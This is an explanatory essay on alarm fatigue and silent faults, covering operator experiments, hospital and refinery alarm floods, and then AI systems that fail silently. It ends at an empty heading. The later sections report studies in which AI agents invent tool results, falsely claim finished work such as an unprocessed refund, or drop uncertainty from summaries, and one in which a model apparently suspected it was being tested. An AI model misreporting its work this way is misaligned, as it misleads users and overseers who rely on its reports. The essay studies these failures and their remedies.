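Manzey and colleagues found that average response rates can hide large differences between people. In their first experiment, 56 students ordered supplies for a simulated chemical plant while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. The students could not verify the alarms. By the second block of 100 containers, those whose alarms were right 10 percent of the time responded to about 16 percent of them. Across the three groups whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 of 35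 students ignored more than 90 percent of alarms, another 16 responded to some but not others, and three responded to nearly all. In the two groups with more reliable alarms, 16 of 21 students responded to nearly every one.

The scoring partly explains why so many students gave up. They lost two points for a wrong decision of either kind, so the threshold rule gives 50 percent, and they could earn the most points by ignoring every alarm whose chance of being real was below that. A nurse risks far more by ignoring a real alarm than by responding to a false one, so might keep responding for longer. But the experiment suggests designers can't rely on an average response rate. A unit where staff respond to half of all alarms may have some nurses who always respond and others who almost never do.

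False alarms also slow people down when they do respond. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) asked 32 students to follow a moving target with a joystick and press a key whenever a hard-to-read gauge left its safe range. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, one had an alarm that gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials, and one had an alarm that missed 32 of the 40 faults.

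| Alarm | Average response time, all faults | Average response time after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | None sounded |
| Perfect | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Missed 32 faults | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |
| Gave 32 false alarms | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |

Students who got frequent false alarms responded more slowly than students who had no alarm. They still responded to 93 percent of the true alarms, but the delay suggests that they checked the gauge first.

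The experiment tested a distinction between compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which is feeling free to do something else while it is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance. As predicted, students whose alarm missed faults still responded to it at full speed but watched the gauge themselves, and they noticed 95 percent of the faults it missed. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Even while the alarm was silent, students whose alarm gave false warnings followed the target less accurately than those with a perfect alarm, which suggests that they were looking at the gauge.

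Eye tracking supports this explanation. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where people looked while flying simulated drones with a system monitor that was right 60 percent of the time. Dixon and colleagues reported that frequent false alarms drew pilots' attention to the gauges and away from their other tasks.

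The study by Dixon and colleagues doesn't show that misses are harmless. Each group had only about eight students, half of the trials contained a fault, and the researchers told the students in advance which kind of error to expect. The operators at FirstEnergy had no warning that their alarms could miss everything, so they had no reason to watch the displays more closely.

### Putting the lost response into the calculation

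The threshold rule can account for this effect if C_false includes the later harm from a false alarm. Suppose each false alarm makes the pharmacist 0.1 percentage points less likely to respond to each of the next ten real faults. If each ignored fault costs $5,000, the expected loss is 0.001 × 10 × $5,000, or $50. Adding this to the $5 of wasted time raises C_false to $55 and the threshold for p from 0.1 percent to about 1.1 percent.

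These figures are invented, and alarm designers are unlikely to know the real ones, but the experiments still give a rough idea of the size of the effect. If operators match their response rate to the share of alarms that are true, and have no way to check them, they will respond to only about 9 percent of faults with the detector that has 99 percent detection and 1 percent false alarms. A stricter detector might catch 90 percent of faults with 0.1 percent false alarms. About 47 percent of its alarms would be true, and operators would respond to about 43 percent of all faults, nearly five times as many as with the first detector, even though the stricter one misses ten times as many.

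The advantage shrinks if operators can check an alarm quickly. When Manzey and colleagues let participants compare the alarm with the underlying data, they left far fewer alarms unanswered. This held even when checking took more effort, although an additional task affected the result. A designer who can't make an alarm more accurate should therefore at least show the underlying data beside it.

### Alarm counts in hospitals

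Hospital alarms are false about as often as alarms in the worst laboratory conditions. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

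Four nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 alarms for six serious heart-rhythm problems and judged 88.8 percent of them false. That percentage should be interpreted with caution because one patient produced 45 percent of the alarms. That patient's heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the electrodes, so the monitor kept failing to count beats, although the signal from the chest electrode was strong enough to use. The false alarm rate ranged from 32 percent for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping, to 97 percent for one kind of slow rhythm.

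Even true alarms often required no action from the nurse. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, there were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm. Only 12 lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. A nurse who had learned from the other 156 to expect the rhythm to correct itself would have been wrong in the 12 cases that most needed treatment.

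Staff who hear too many alarms become less sensitive to them, a problem called alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues describe a 2010 death in which a monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

But the San Francisco study counted alarms and did not measure how staff responded to them. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) acknowledges that researchers generally accept a link between the number of alarms and fatigue, but lack evidence of exactly how strong it is and disagree about how to measure fatigue. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) surveyed 70 nurses in five German units. Nurses who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more fatigue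 than those who worked less. With so few nurses, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and nurses who feel tired of alarms may still respond to them.

Counts for a single bed also understate how many alarms a nurse hears. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) describes nurses who look after several patients at once and must choose between alarms at different beds. Equipment other than patient monitors adds more alarms. Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, counted 426 alarms during 40 hours of observation in a Brazilian heart unit, of which 199 came from infusion pumps, ventilators and other such equipment.

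### Rate targets and the flood at Milford Haven

Industry has tried to limit the problem by setting targets for the number of alarms. ABB's *Alarm Management – A Practical Guide* (2021), a webinar from a control-system vendor, compares the targets in IEC 62682 with those in the third edition of EEMUA 191. EEMUA 191 recommends an average of fewer than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation and fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. IEC 62682 has similar limits and adds that fewer than 1 percent of ten-minute periods should contain more than ten alarms.

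IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood. The flood ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. An intensive care unit with 16 occupied beds and the San Francisco alarm rate would have about 21 audible alarms every ten minutes, which is a permanent flood by this measure. The comparison is rough because several nurses share those alarms, while the industrial targets usually apply to one operator.

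On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists excessive alarms among the failings because they made the operators' response less effective. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and the screens gave no overview of the process. Operators therefore had to find a silent fault while alarms were sounding for many others.

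Operators can't work through an alarm list that grows faster than they can read it. HPOG, which advises the oil and gas industry on human performance, warns that operators in an emergency quickly abandon the list when as few as ten alarms arrive per minute. Its briefing note cites an incident at Esso's Longford plant in Australia that produced 8,500 alarms, or 12 per minute.

A target for the total number of alarms does not ensure that they are useful. A plant with six false alarms an hour and no real ones would come close to meeting the EEMUA average. But the target does limit how many checks a designer can add. If software checks 500 readings once an hour with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, it produces five false alarms an hour, leaving room for only one other alarm. At 0.1 percent, it produces one false alarm every two hours.

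A few badly set alarms often produce most of the alarm activity. HPOG describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms accounted for 85 percent of activity, and one of them sounded 921 times in a week. After a review, the company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15 percent, which reduced the average alarm rate by 26 percent. ABB, which sells this kind of work, reports a much larger improvement from a project it led at an Egyptian gas plant, where the rate fell from 400 alarms every ten minutes to eight. The final rate was still eight times the EEMUA target.

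### What the remedies can hide

The usual remedies delay, combine or remove alarms. Each can therefore create a new silent fault.

A delay holds back an alarm until the condition has lasted for a set time. In the San Francisco study, one heart unit had 6,196 alarms for changes in the ST segment, a part of the heartbeat trace that can reveal poor blood supply to the heart. The diagnostic definition requires a change lasting at least a minute, but 91 percent of the alarms ended sooner. A one-minute delay would have removed these without hiding any change that met the definition. The same delay would be much riskier for ventricular tachycardia, because staff would start responding to an emergency a minute later.

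A delay can also hide an intermittent fault indefinitely. If the cold room's link repeatedly drops for three minutes and recovers for ten seconds, an age limit of three and a half minutes will never trigger. The software should count short dropouts and report them to maintenance staff when they become frequent.

A deadband stops an alarm from repeating when a reading hovers around its limit. The cold room's alarm could start at 6 °C and clear only when the temperature falls below 5.5 °C. One patient in the San Francisco study had an average heart rate of 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the monitor's high limit was set at 130. The monitor produced 15,433 high-rate alarms in six days. Drew and colleagues suggest raising that patient's limit to 150. A deadband that kept the alarm active until the rate fell below 120 would probably also have prevented most of the repeats.

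But while an alarm stays active, a second problem doesn't trigger a new sound. If the cold room reaches 6 °C, falls to 5.7 °C and then starts warming again because the cooler has failed, the pharmacist hears only the first alarm. A separate alarm at a higher temperature, or one for a rapid rise, would alert the pharmacist to the second problem.

Grouping replaces many alarms that have one cause, such as a failed network switch, with a single alarm for the cause. However, a sensor in the group may fail for a different reason, and the operator will assume that the switch explains it. When the switch recovers, the software must check each reading again and announce any that are still missing. An active group alarm should sound again if a more important reading joins the group. The software must also identify the cause correctly. If it reports a switch failure when the cause is a power failure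 that has also stopped the cooler, the pharmacist may call the IT department and leave the vaccines in the cooler.

Suppression removes an alarm when it would be meaningless, such as a low-flow alarm when the pump is off on purpose. Operators can also shelve an alarm, which silences it for a limited time. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management* lists both as techniques for preventing overload, along with "eclipsing", in which a "high" alarm disappears once the more serious "high-high" alarm sounds.

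When an alarm is suppressed, operators hear the same silence as when the plant is healthy. Drew and colleagues note that American device regulators have warned of deaths after staff silenced alarms on patient monitors. An alarm that an operator has shelved, or temporarily silenced, should therefore return automatically, remain on a visible list and be included in the handover to the next shift. Automatic suppression needs a further check because it depends on another signal, which may be out of date. For example, if software silences a high-temperature alarm while a cooler defrosts and the "defrosting" signal stops updating, the alarm can stay silent all night. Suppression should end when that signal is too old or when the longest normal defrost time has passed, whichever comes first.

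A graded alarm indicates how likely a fault is to be real. In the example with two probes, a difference of 0.4 to 0.6 °C could produce a quiet "possible probe fault" message and a larger difference a louder "probable probe fault" alarm. If a probe has drifted in 1 of 1,000 checks, the louder alarm is correct about 38 percent of the time and the quiet message only about 0.6 percent. Even "probable" overstates a 38 percent likelihood, so designers need to calculate these percentages before they choose the wording. About 14 percent of drifted probes would produce only the quiet message in a given check, and the laboratory results suggest that many operators would learn to ignore it. It is better for the software to respond to the smaller difference by taking more readings before it alerts anyone.

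### Do alarms for stale readings only add noise?

If operators already have too many alarms, adding more for stale readings could make matters worse. The San Francisco figures offer some support for this objection. The monitors produced 791,632 technical alarms about the equipment. At least 79 percent were silent messages about noisy signals or a single loose electrode, but the remaining 162,808 could account for up to 43 percent of all the alarms the nurses heard.

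Equipment is also usually working normally when its readings are lost. In the earlier example with unrelated failures, the cooler had failed on only 1 percent of the nights when the radio link dropped. A pharmacist who checks the cold room after 20 lost links and finds 5 °C each time may well stop checking. All 20 alarms were correct, because the readings had stopped, but they could have the same effect as false alarms.

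Raising a single "monitoring lost" alarm for everything behind a failed switch partly addresses the objection, because it prevents a flood of hundreds of staleness alarms. The operator can open a list of the affected readings. The single alarm also replaces any process alarms the software would otherwise raise by treating missing values as zeros.

Grouping helps less when readings fail separately. One alarm for the whole unit would not have helped much in San Francisco, where many of the technical problems came from electrodes and sensors on individual patients. Designers could copy how the monitors there handled noise on the heart signal, which let staff ignore brief disturbances. The noise at first produced only a silent "Artifact" message. If it continued until the monitor could no longer detect dangerous rhythms, the monitor sounded an "Arrhythmia Suspend" alarm with a continuous foghorn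 tone.

The same approach would work in the cold room. The software would log a single late reading and sound the alarm only when it could no longer detect a cooler failure in time for someone to move the vaccines.

None of these experiments tested alarms for lost monitoring, so it is uncertain how quickly operators would tire of them. Wording the alarm as "no temperature readings since 02:00" rather than "cold room may be too warm" may help, because an operator who then finds the room at 5 °C will see a successful check rather than a false alarm. Better wording will not be enough if the alarm sounds several times a night. In that case the pharmacy should repair the unreliable link, since raising the alarm's threshold would only hide the problem.

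## How AI systems fail without saying so

A conventional display can keep showing a measurement after it is out of date. An AI system can also produce a plausible value that no instrument measured. Suppose the pharmacy adds a model, a program trained on past records, that predicts the cold room's temperature. If the radio link drops, the predictions can keep rising and falling like a live reading, so the pharmacist won't see a frozen number that could reveal the fault.

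AI systems also have more parts that can fail. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) divides them into 11 layers. The lowest are hardware, power, system software and the code libraries for building models. Above these are the models, their data, the applications, the software that runs them in real time, monitoring and continued learning. The top layer is planning by agents, which are AI programs that choose and carry out a series of steps.

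A fault can do damage far from where it started. For example, a hardware memory error can silently alter the numbers inside a trained model, which then makes systematic mistakes. Lin and Zhang list silent failure, undetected drift and alert fatigue as typical faults of the monitoring layer itself. Their list can help a designer find gaps, but it doesn't measure which layer fails most often.

### Filling in a missing input

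Most models need a value for every input. When one is missing, the surrounding program often substitutes the last value received or an average from the training data.

Suppose the pharmacy's model estimates the chance that the cold room will exceed 8 °C overnight from the outdoor temperature T, using the formula 1/(1 + e^(6 − 0.2T)). The estimate is 2.7 percent on a 12 °C night and 50 percent on a 30 °C night. If the weather feed fails on a 30 °C night and the program fills in the yearly average of 12 °C, the model will calculate correctly from the wrong temperature, and the screen will show a 97 percent chance that the vaccines are safe instead of 50 percent.

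A forecast should have the worst quality grade among its inputs, like any other calculated value. The program could also run the model over the range of plausible temperatures and show "between 3 and 50 percent", so the pharmacist can see that the forecast is no use tonight.

An AI model can sometimes catch other people's software substituting a number for a failed measurement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a test in which the model analysed data with existing code. Some of the data had missing values, and some of the code replaced broken measurements with zero. Opus 5 pointed out the problem every time, as two earlier models had. Anthropic calls the planted errors obvious, though, and a zero in a column of room temperatures is much easier to spot than a believable 12 °C.

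### Switching to a backup model

AI services sometimes send a request to a different model from the one the customer chose, for example because the main model is overloaded or a safety check has intervened. Anthropic's classifiers, programs that screen requests to Opus 5, can end a conversation or pass it to the older Opus 4.8. When Anthropic repeated its behaviour tests with this fallback, the combined system did worse on several measures than Opus 5 alone. The company still considers the combination safer, because the older model is less able to help someone cause harm.

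The switch is therefore deliberate and often sensible. It becomes an unannounced fault if the person relying on the answer needs the main model's abilities and doesn't learn that another model has replaced it. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort urgent messages. The main model sorts 98 percent correctly, the backup sorts 90 percent correctly, and the backup handles 5 percent of the messages. Monthly accuracy barely drops, to 97.6 percent, but messages sent to the backup are five times as likely to be sorted incorrectly. Recording which model handled each message would reveal the difference.

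### How drift detection works

A model can also become less accurate while every component works, because the world no longer resembles its training data. Engineers call a change in the data "drift". A drift detector compares a recent sample with a reference sample from a period when the model worked well, and raises an alarm when the difference between them passes a threshold.

One common measure is the population stability index. The detector sorts the values in each sample into ranges. For each range, it subtracts the reference share from the recent share and multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the recent share to the reference share. The index is the sum of these products.

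| Outdoor temperature | Reference share | Recent share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 °C | 30% | 10% | 0.22 |
| 10 to 20 °C | 50% | 40% | 0.02 |
| Above 20 °C | 20% | 50% | 0.27 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.52 |

(The contributions add up to 0.52 before rounding.) A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a large shift, so this detector would raise an alarm.

The only change is that summer has arrived. If the training data included several summers, the model may be as accurate as ever, in which case the alarm is false for the pharmacist's purposes. The opposite case, a failure with no alarm, is more dangerous. Suppose the seal on the cold-room door wears out, so that the room warms twice as fast in the same weather. The weather data look the same as before and the index stays near zero, but the forecasts are wrong. A detector that monitors only inputs can't detect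 a change in how those inputs relate to the outcome.

The index can also exceed 0.25 by chance when the sample is small. With ten ranges and only 50 recent readings, this would happen roughly one time in five. Larger samples fix this, but collecting 500 readings takes well over a year if the model makes one forecast a night.

Finding out whether a model is making more errors requires comparing its predictions with what happened. The pharmacy can do this each morning. A hospital that predicts which patients will develop an infection may have to wait days or weeks, and staff may have treated some patients because of the prediction, which changes the outcome. Drift in the inputs is therefore most useful as a reason to check a batch of results early. It is a poor way to detect a lost weather feed, which a limit on the age of the data would catch within minutes.

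### What a model's confidence can reveal

Many models attach a confidence score to each answer. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. Low confidence can be a useful warning when the input is unclear, as with a blurred photograph.

A model's confidence score can't reveal a fault that can't be detected from the input. If the input doesn't include the age of a reading, the model gives the same confidence for a stale 5.0 °C as for a live one.

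Good calibration on average can also hide rare failures. Suppose a model always gives 90 percent confidence. It is right 90 percent of the time with fresh data but only 50 percent of the time with stale data, which it receives in one case out of 100. Overall, it is right 89.6 percent of the time. An auditor would call that excellent calibration, although the model's confidence is 40 percentage points too high whenever the data are stale.

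Language models can sound certain without good reason. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. On a test of factual questions without web access, Opus 5 gave more correct answers than Opus 4.8 but also more wrong ones. A more capable model isn't necessarily better at declining to answer when it should.

### Agents that accept a bad result

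Agents do much of their work through tool calls, which are requests to another program to read a file, search a database or send a message. When a call fails, the agent can report the failure, try something else or make up the missing result. What it does depends heavily on what the tool sends back.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash questions that it could answer only with a tool, such as what the balance of a fictional bank account was. The tool never returned a usable answer. In 14.1 percent of 688 cases, the model misled the user by giving a value that the tool's result didn't support or by blaming a restriction that didn't exist.

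| What the tool returned | Status attached to it | Misleading answers |
|---|---|---|
| A server error or timeout | Error | 0% |
| A blacked-out value | OK | 45.3% |
| Garbled text | OK | 23.3% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | OK | 18.6% |
| Data without the field requested | OK | 14.0% |
| Nothing | OK | 8.1% |
| A reply cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |

Each row with an "OK" status has only 86 cases, so the order of neighbouring rows is uncertain, but the gap between "error" and "OK" is clear. The model also passed on bad values, and only one of the study's 5,111 responses gave a value with a warning that it might be unreliable.

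The same thing happens in longer tasks. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks using real files, databases and a local web server, and made one tool fail in each run. In one case, an agent had to add up revenue but received only half the rows. It reported $32,000, when the true total was $48,750. Nothing in the answer suggested that data were missing.

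Over 2,100 runs, the agents gave a correct answer 45.6 percent of the time, admitted failure or gave no result 37.1 percent of the time, and confidently gave a wrong answer 17.3 percent of the time. When data was incomplete, 38.3 percent of runs ended in a confident wrong answer. When the operating system refused access to a file, 15.3 percent did, and 78.1 percent ended in admitted failure or no result. These percentages include some runs in which the planned fault never occurred or had no effect, so they don't exactly measure how the agents respond to a fault.

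Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for the mechanism by which an agent accepts bad data when they first arrive and bases its answer on them. In 91 percent of runs with incomplete or malformed data, the agents repeated the request at most once. Like the pharmacist reading the stale 5.0 °C, they had no error message to make them look again.

The kind of fault explained about 6 percent of the variation in wrong answers, and the choice of agent about 4 percent. Most of the variation came from something else, such as the task or chance. Choosing a better model still helps, since DeepSeek-V4 gave confident wrong answers in 5.5 percent of runs and the small Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9 percent. But Claude Haiku 4.5 gave them in 19.0 percent of runs, even though it solved almost as many tasks as DeepSeek.

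### When the agent has seen the error

An AI model may still report success after seeing an error message. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models a request and a record of a visible tool failure, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test. With ordinary instructions, 22.8 percent of 1,200 responses claimed a success that the evidence didn't support.

This seems to contradict the zero that Sethi and colleagues found for visible errors, but the two studies used different requests. Some of Zhu and colleagues' prompts forced the model to choose an answer or asked it to conceal the failure. In the first three models they tested, the forced-choice prompts produced false claims of success 85 percent of the time, while prompts that were neutral, urgent or hinted at an expected answer produced almost none. Each group of prompts also used different tasks,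 so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Still, a form with boxes for "passed" and "failed" but none for "could not check" looks like a bad idea.

An agent can also act on its own false report. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed to see a travel reservation page without having captured the page. It then created two real calendar events with flight numbers, times and the word "confirmed". Someone who later checked the calendar would find what looked like independent evidence of the booking.

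### False claims that a job is done

An agent may also tell a customer that everything is in order without having changed the records. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the state of the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In one example, an airline agent told a customer that it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it.

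The agents failed in 1,730 conversations and falsely claimed success in 616 of them, which is 36 percent of the failures and 6 percent of all conversations. They falsely claimed success in 45 percent of failures in airline tasks and 47 percent in retail tasks, but only 3 percent in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Readback has a similar advantage over a display of the command sent. Advani cautions that one such setting isn't enough to show that the independent check caused the difference.

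Advani asked five AI models to judge whether agents had completed their tasks, and the models were poor at telling false successes from real ones. On a scale where a perfect judge scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5, none exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification. They tended to accept confident closing language as evidence of success. A much simpler program, trained on the words in known cases, scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. For a task such as a refund, checking the database for the refund would be better still.

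Advani also studied agents that used simulated shopping, payment and calendar apps. Of the 1,879 failed runs in which the agent recorded a final status, 75.8 percent were recorded as "success". The models were fairly old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and the sample left out runs that ended with no status, so the figure may not hold for current agents in general.

| Study | Task | Sample | What counted as a failure to disclose | Rate |
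|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sethi and colleagues | Look up a value with a tool that can't supply it | 688 cases, one model | An unsupported value or a false excuse | 14.1% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Multi-step tasks with a planted fault | 2,100 runs, four agents | A confident wrong answer | 17.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Report on a tool that has visibly failed | 1,200 responses, six models | An unsupported claim of success | 22.8% |
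| Advani, customer service | Change bookings, orders and accounts | 1,730 failed runs, eight model families | A false claim of completion | 36% |
| Advani, personal apps | Shop, pay and send messages | 1,879 failed runs, four model families | A false "success" status | 75.8% |

The rates are not directly comparable because Advani counted only failed runs, while the agents in Kaynar and colleagues' study often recovered from the fault and finished the task.

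### Giving the agent a way to report failure

Sethi and colleagues found that a short added instruction cut the rate of misleading answers from 14.1 to 0.87 percent, with 92 cases improving and one getting worse. It required the model to begin its answer with a line giving the retrieval status as "OK" or "FAILED". Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a word for failure, left the rate at 6.5 percent. None of the instructions supplied with nine widely used frameworks for building AI agents specified what to do when a tool failed.

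Other software can also check the status line. When the model wrote "FAILED", the rest of the answer was an honest report more than 99 percent of the time, but when it left the line out, it made up an answer nearly half the time. A program should therefore treat a missing line as a fault, as a watchdog does with a missing heartbeat.

Zhu and colleagues got a similar result using a longer form with separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action. False claims of success fell from 22.8 to 0.8 percent, compared with a drop to 9.3 percent from a general instruction to be open about limitations. The share of useful responses rose from 74.9 to 98.8 percent, because a user can do more with "the attachment is missing, please send it again" than with a made-up summary.

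Every tool in both studies had failed, so the results can't show how often the same instructions would make a model report failure when the tool had worked. If these false reports were common, users would learn to ignore the word "FAILED", as operators learn to ignore an alarm that is often false.

Kaynar and colleagues instead supervised the agent from outside, using a stronger model to watch it and ordinary code to check its final answer. The code looked for the answer's main values in the tools' output and recalculated totals. In an earlier version, the supervising model alone decided whether an answer was made up, and it rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. With the code checks, correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent and confident wrong ones fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent.

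Recalculating a total won't catch every error. If a tool returns only half the revenue rows, adding them up again gives the same wrong total. The checker also needs the expected row count, which must come from the database rather than from the incomplete reply.

### What developers publish

Figures from everyday use are scarce, and developers tend to count undisclosed failures together with other problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol redid the last step of 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to AI models, with another AI model simulating the tools' replies. An automated monitor flagged low-severity misbehaviour in 13.62 percent of Astra's runs and 19.46 percent of Sol's. This category covers other behaviour as well as exaggerated claims of success, so the figures don't show what share of failed steps the models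 disclosed. Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol, so it may behave differently in real work.

Anthropic measures false claims of completion separately, with one score in an automated audit of about 3,200 investigations per model. It reports that Opus 5 misled users about as often as Anthropic's recent models or less often, and was much better at admitting its own bad or careless work. The audit scores combine how often something happened with how serious it was, so they can't be used to calculate how often a model discloses its failures.

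*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of Anthropic's tests on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that when a request called for an ability the model didn't have, it avoided making up a result 84.8 percent of the time, compared with 26.0 percent for the earlier Opus 4.6. Earlier models had often written out imaginary tool calls and results, as if a database had replied. Mythos Preview still invented something in about one response in seven in these tests.

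### A summary that leaves out the fault

A summary can hide a fault even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose a vaccine cold room stays at 5 °C for 11 hours overnight and at 9 °C for one hour. An AI assistant that writes "the room averaged 5.3 °C overnight" is correct, but it has left out the hour that may have ruined the vaccines. Similarly, a summary that accurately covers 199 of the night's 200 log entries scores 99.5 percent for coverage, but it may still be worthless if the missing entry records the fault.

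Doubt can disappear in the same way. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "uncertainty laundering" for turning a poorly supported output into a polished document that no longer shows the doubt. For example, a note that reads "probe reading uncertain since 02:00" becomes "temperature stable" in the morning report, and a manager who reads only the report has no reason to ask about the probe. The paper presents an argument and does not measure how often this happens.

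Recommendations include showing the exact passages behind a claim, adding times to retrieved material and displaying conflicts between sources. For alarms, a simpler precaution is to have the alarm software itself print every unresolved high-priority fault at the top of the page and let the assistant summarize only the rest.

### Steering that stops without a warning

A driver who lets a car steer itself has much less time to notice a failure than a pharmacist does. Suppose a 1.8 m wide car is centred in a 3.6 m wide lane, so it can move 0.9 m sideways before a wheel reaches the line. It is travelling at 90 km/h, or 25 m/s, when the automatic steering stops and the wheels point straight ahead. On a bend of radius R, the car moves sideways by about (25t)²/(2R) metres in t seconds.

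| Road | Time until a wheel reaches the line |
|---|---|
| Bend with a radius of 750 m | 1.5 s |
| Bend with a radius of 3,000 m | 2.9 s |
| Straight road, car pointing half a degree off course | 4.1 s |

The driver can't use all of this time. Half a second after the failure on the tighter bend, the car has drifted only 10 cm, which is easy to miss. With a warning at the moment of failure, the driver could start to respond before the drift became visible.

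Mole and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, studied silent steering failures in a driving simulator. Drivers responded sooner when the failure was severe and later when they were also doing a mental task. This suggests that they relied on the car's movement to notice the fault, which is a weaker cue when the car drifts gently. A less severe failure leaves the driver more time to respond, but the driver also takes longer to notice it. Mole and colleagues used these responses to build a statistical model, which predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

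*Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns after silent automation failures* (Louw et al., 2019) found that doing a task unrelated to driving changed how people responded and where they looked after the steering failed. A driver watching a phone can't see the lane markings move, so a warning light on the dashboard would be little help without a sound or vibration.

Drivers in a simulator are in no physical danger and may expect something to go wrong, so their response times may not match those on a real road. The car can warn the driver only if it detects the fault. If the software mistakes a line of tar for the lane marking, every component may be working normally while the car steers out of its lane.

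### Fresh data and the wrong task

Robots have the same problem. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it in a particular place. The gripper closes but doesn't hold the cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grip may have been unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late. The closed gripper looks the same in all three cases, so the robot needs evidence from each component to tell them apart.

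An age limit on the position estimate would catch one of these causes. Suppose the cup is on a conveyor moving at 0.2 m/s and the estimate is 0.3 seconds old. The cup has moved 6 cm, enough to make the gripper miss. If the robot can tolerate an error of 1 cm, it should reject any estimate more than 0.05 seconds old and stop or take a new picture. If the cup were on a table and nobody touched it, an estimate several minutes old could still be good.

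The age limit doesn't show whether the robot is doing the right job. Gao and colleagues point out that the robot can make every washing movement successfully and still leave the cup dirty, so cleanliness needs a separate check. Likewise, a robot in the pharmacy might receive fresh data, pick up every box of vaccine successfully and put them all in the freezer. Its own sensors would report a completed job, and only a thermometer beside the boxes would show that the vaccines were about to freeze.

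## Whether a deployed AI system should announce safety-critical faults

Suppose a water company gives its control room an AI assistant that reads the plant's instruments and logs, answers questions and writes the shift report. While an operator waits for the report, the assistant finds that a gas detector has stopped sending measurements. Whether it should announce the fault depends on three separate questions.

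A deployed AI system should report a fault it finds in equipment if somebody needs to act and no existing alarm has told them. It should also report faults in itself, such as a failed database search, but nobody should take the absence of a report as evidence that the system is working. Whether it should interrupt other work to report a fault depends on the time available. If writing and reading the shift report takes 10 minutes and the operator has an hour to start responding, the fault can go at the top of the report. If the operator has to start within five minutes, the system must interrupt.

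### Reasons to announce

An AI system may be the only thing that can detect a fault. For example, it might find that a chlorine cylinder is losing weight faster than the dosing equipment uses the gas, when the two figures are on different screens and neither has crossed its alarm limit. Faults in the AI system itself can be even harder for others to find. If its search of the maintenance log times out, readers of the finished report can't tell that the log was left out.

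But if nobody else can detect the fault, nobody can easily tell whether the warning is right. The assistant should therefore show its evidence, here the two rates and when they were measured, so that the operator can check the subtraction. Engineers should also build ordinary alarms for the faults they can foresee, because comparing two rates doesn't require AI. The assistant is most useful when it finds a combination that nobody foresaw, but it won't have been tested on those cases.

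Another reason to announce a fault is that the next scheduled report can come too late. Suppose a fault leaves 30 minutes to prevent harm and the response takes 20, so the operator has to start within 10. If the assistant mentions faults only in an hourly report, a fault that starts at a random moment has a one in six chance of being reported in time. The assistant should usually wait for another measurement if it will arrive in a minute and could settle whether there is a fault, but this doesn't justify waiting for the next report.

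Operators also take silence to mean that nothing is wrong. A fluent report strengthens this impression because it looks complete, so a reader who sees nothing about detector 7 will assume it is fine. Announcing faults only partly solves this, because an assistant that has crashed or skipped the detector also announces nothing. The report should state what it covers, for example "38 of 40 instruments checked at 14:30, no current data from two". Ordinary code should do the counting so that the figure doesn't depend on the model's report of what it checked.

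### Reasons for restraint

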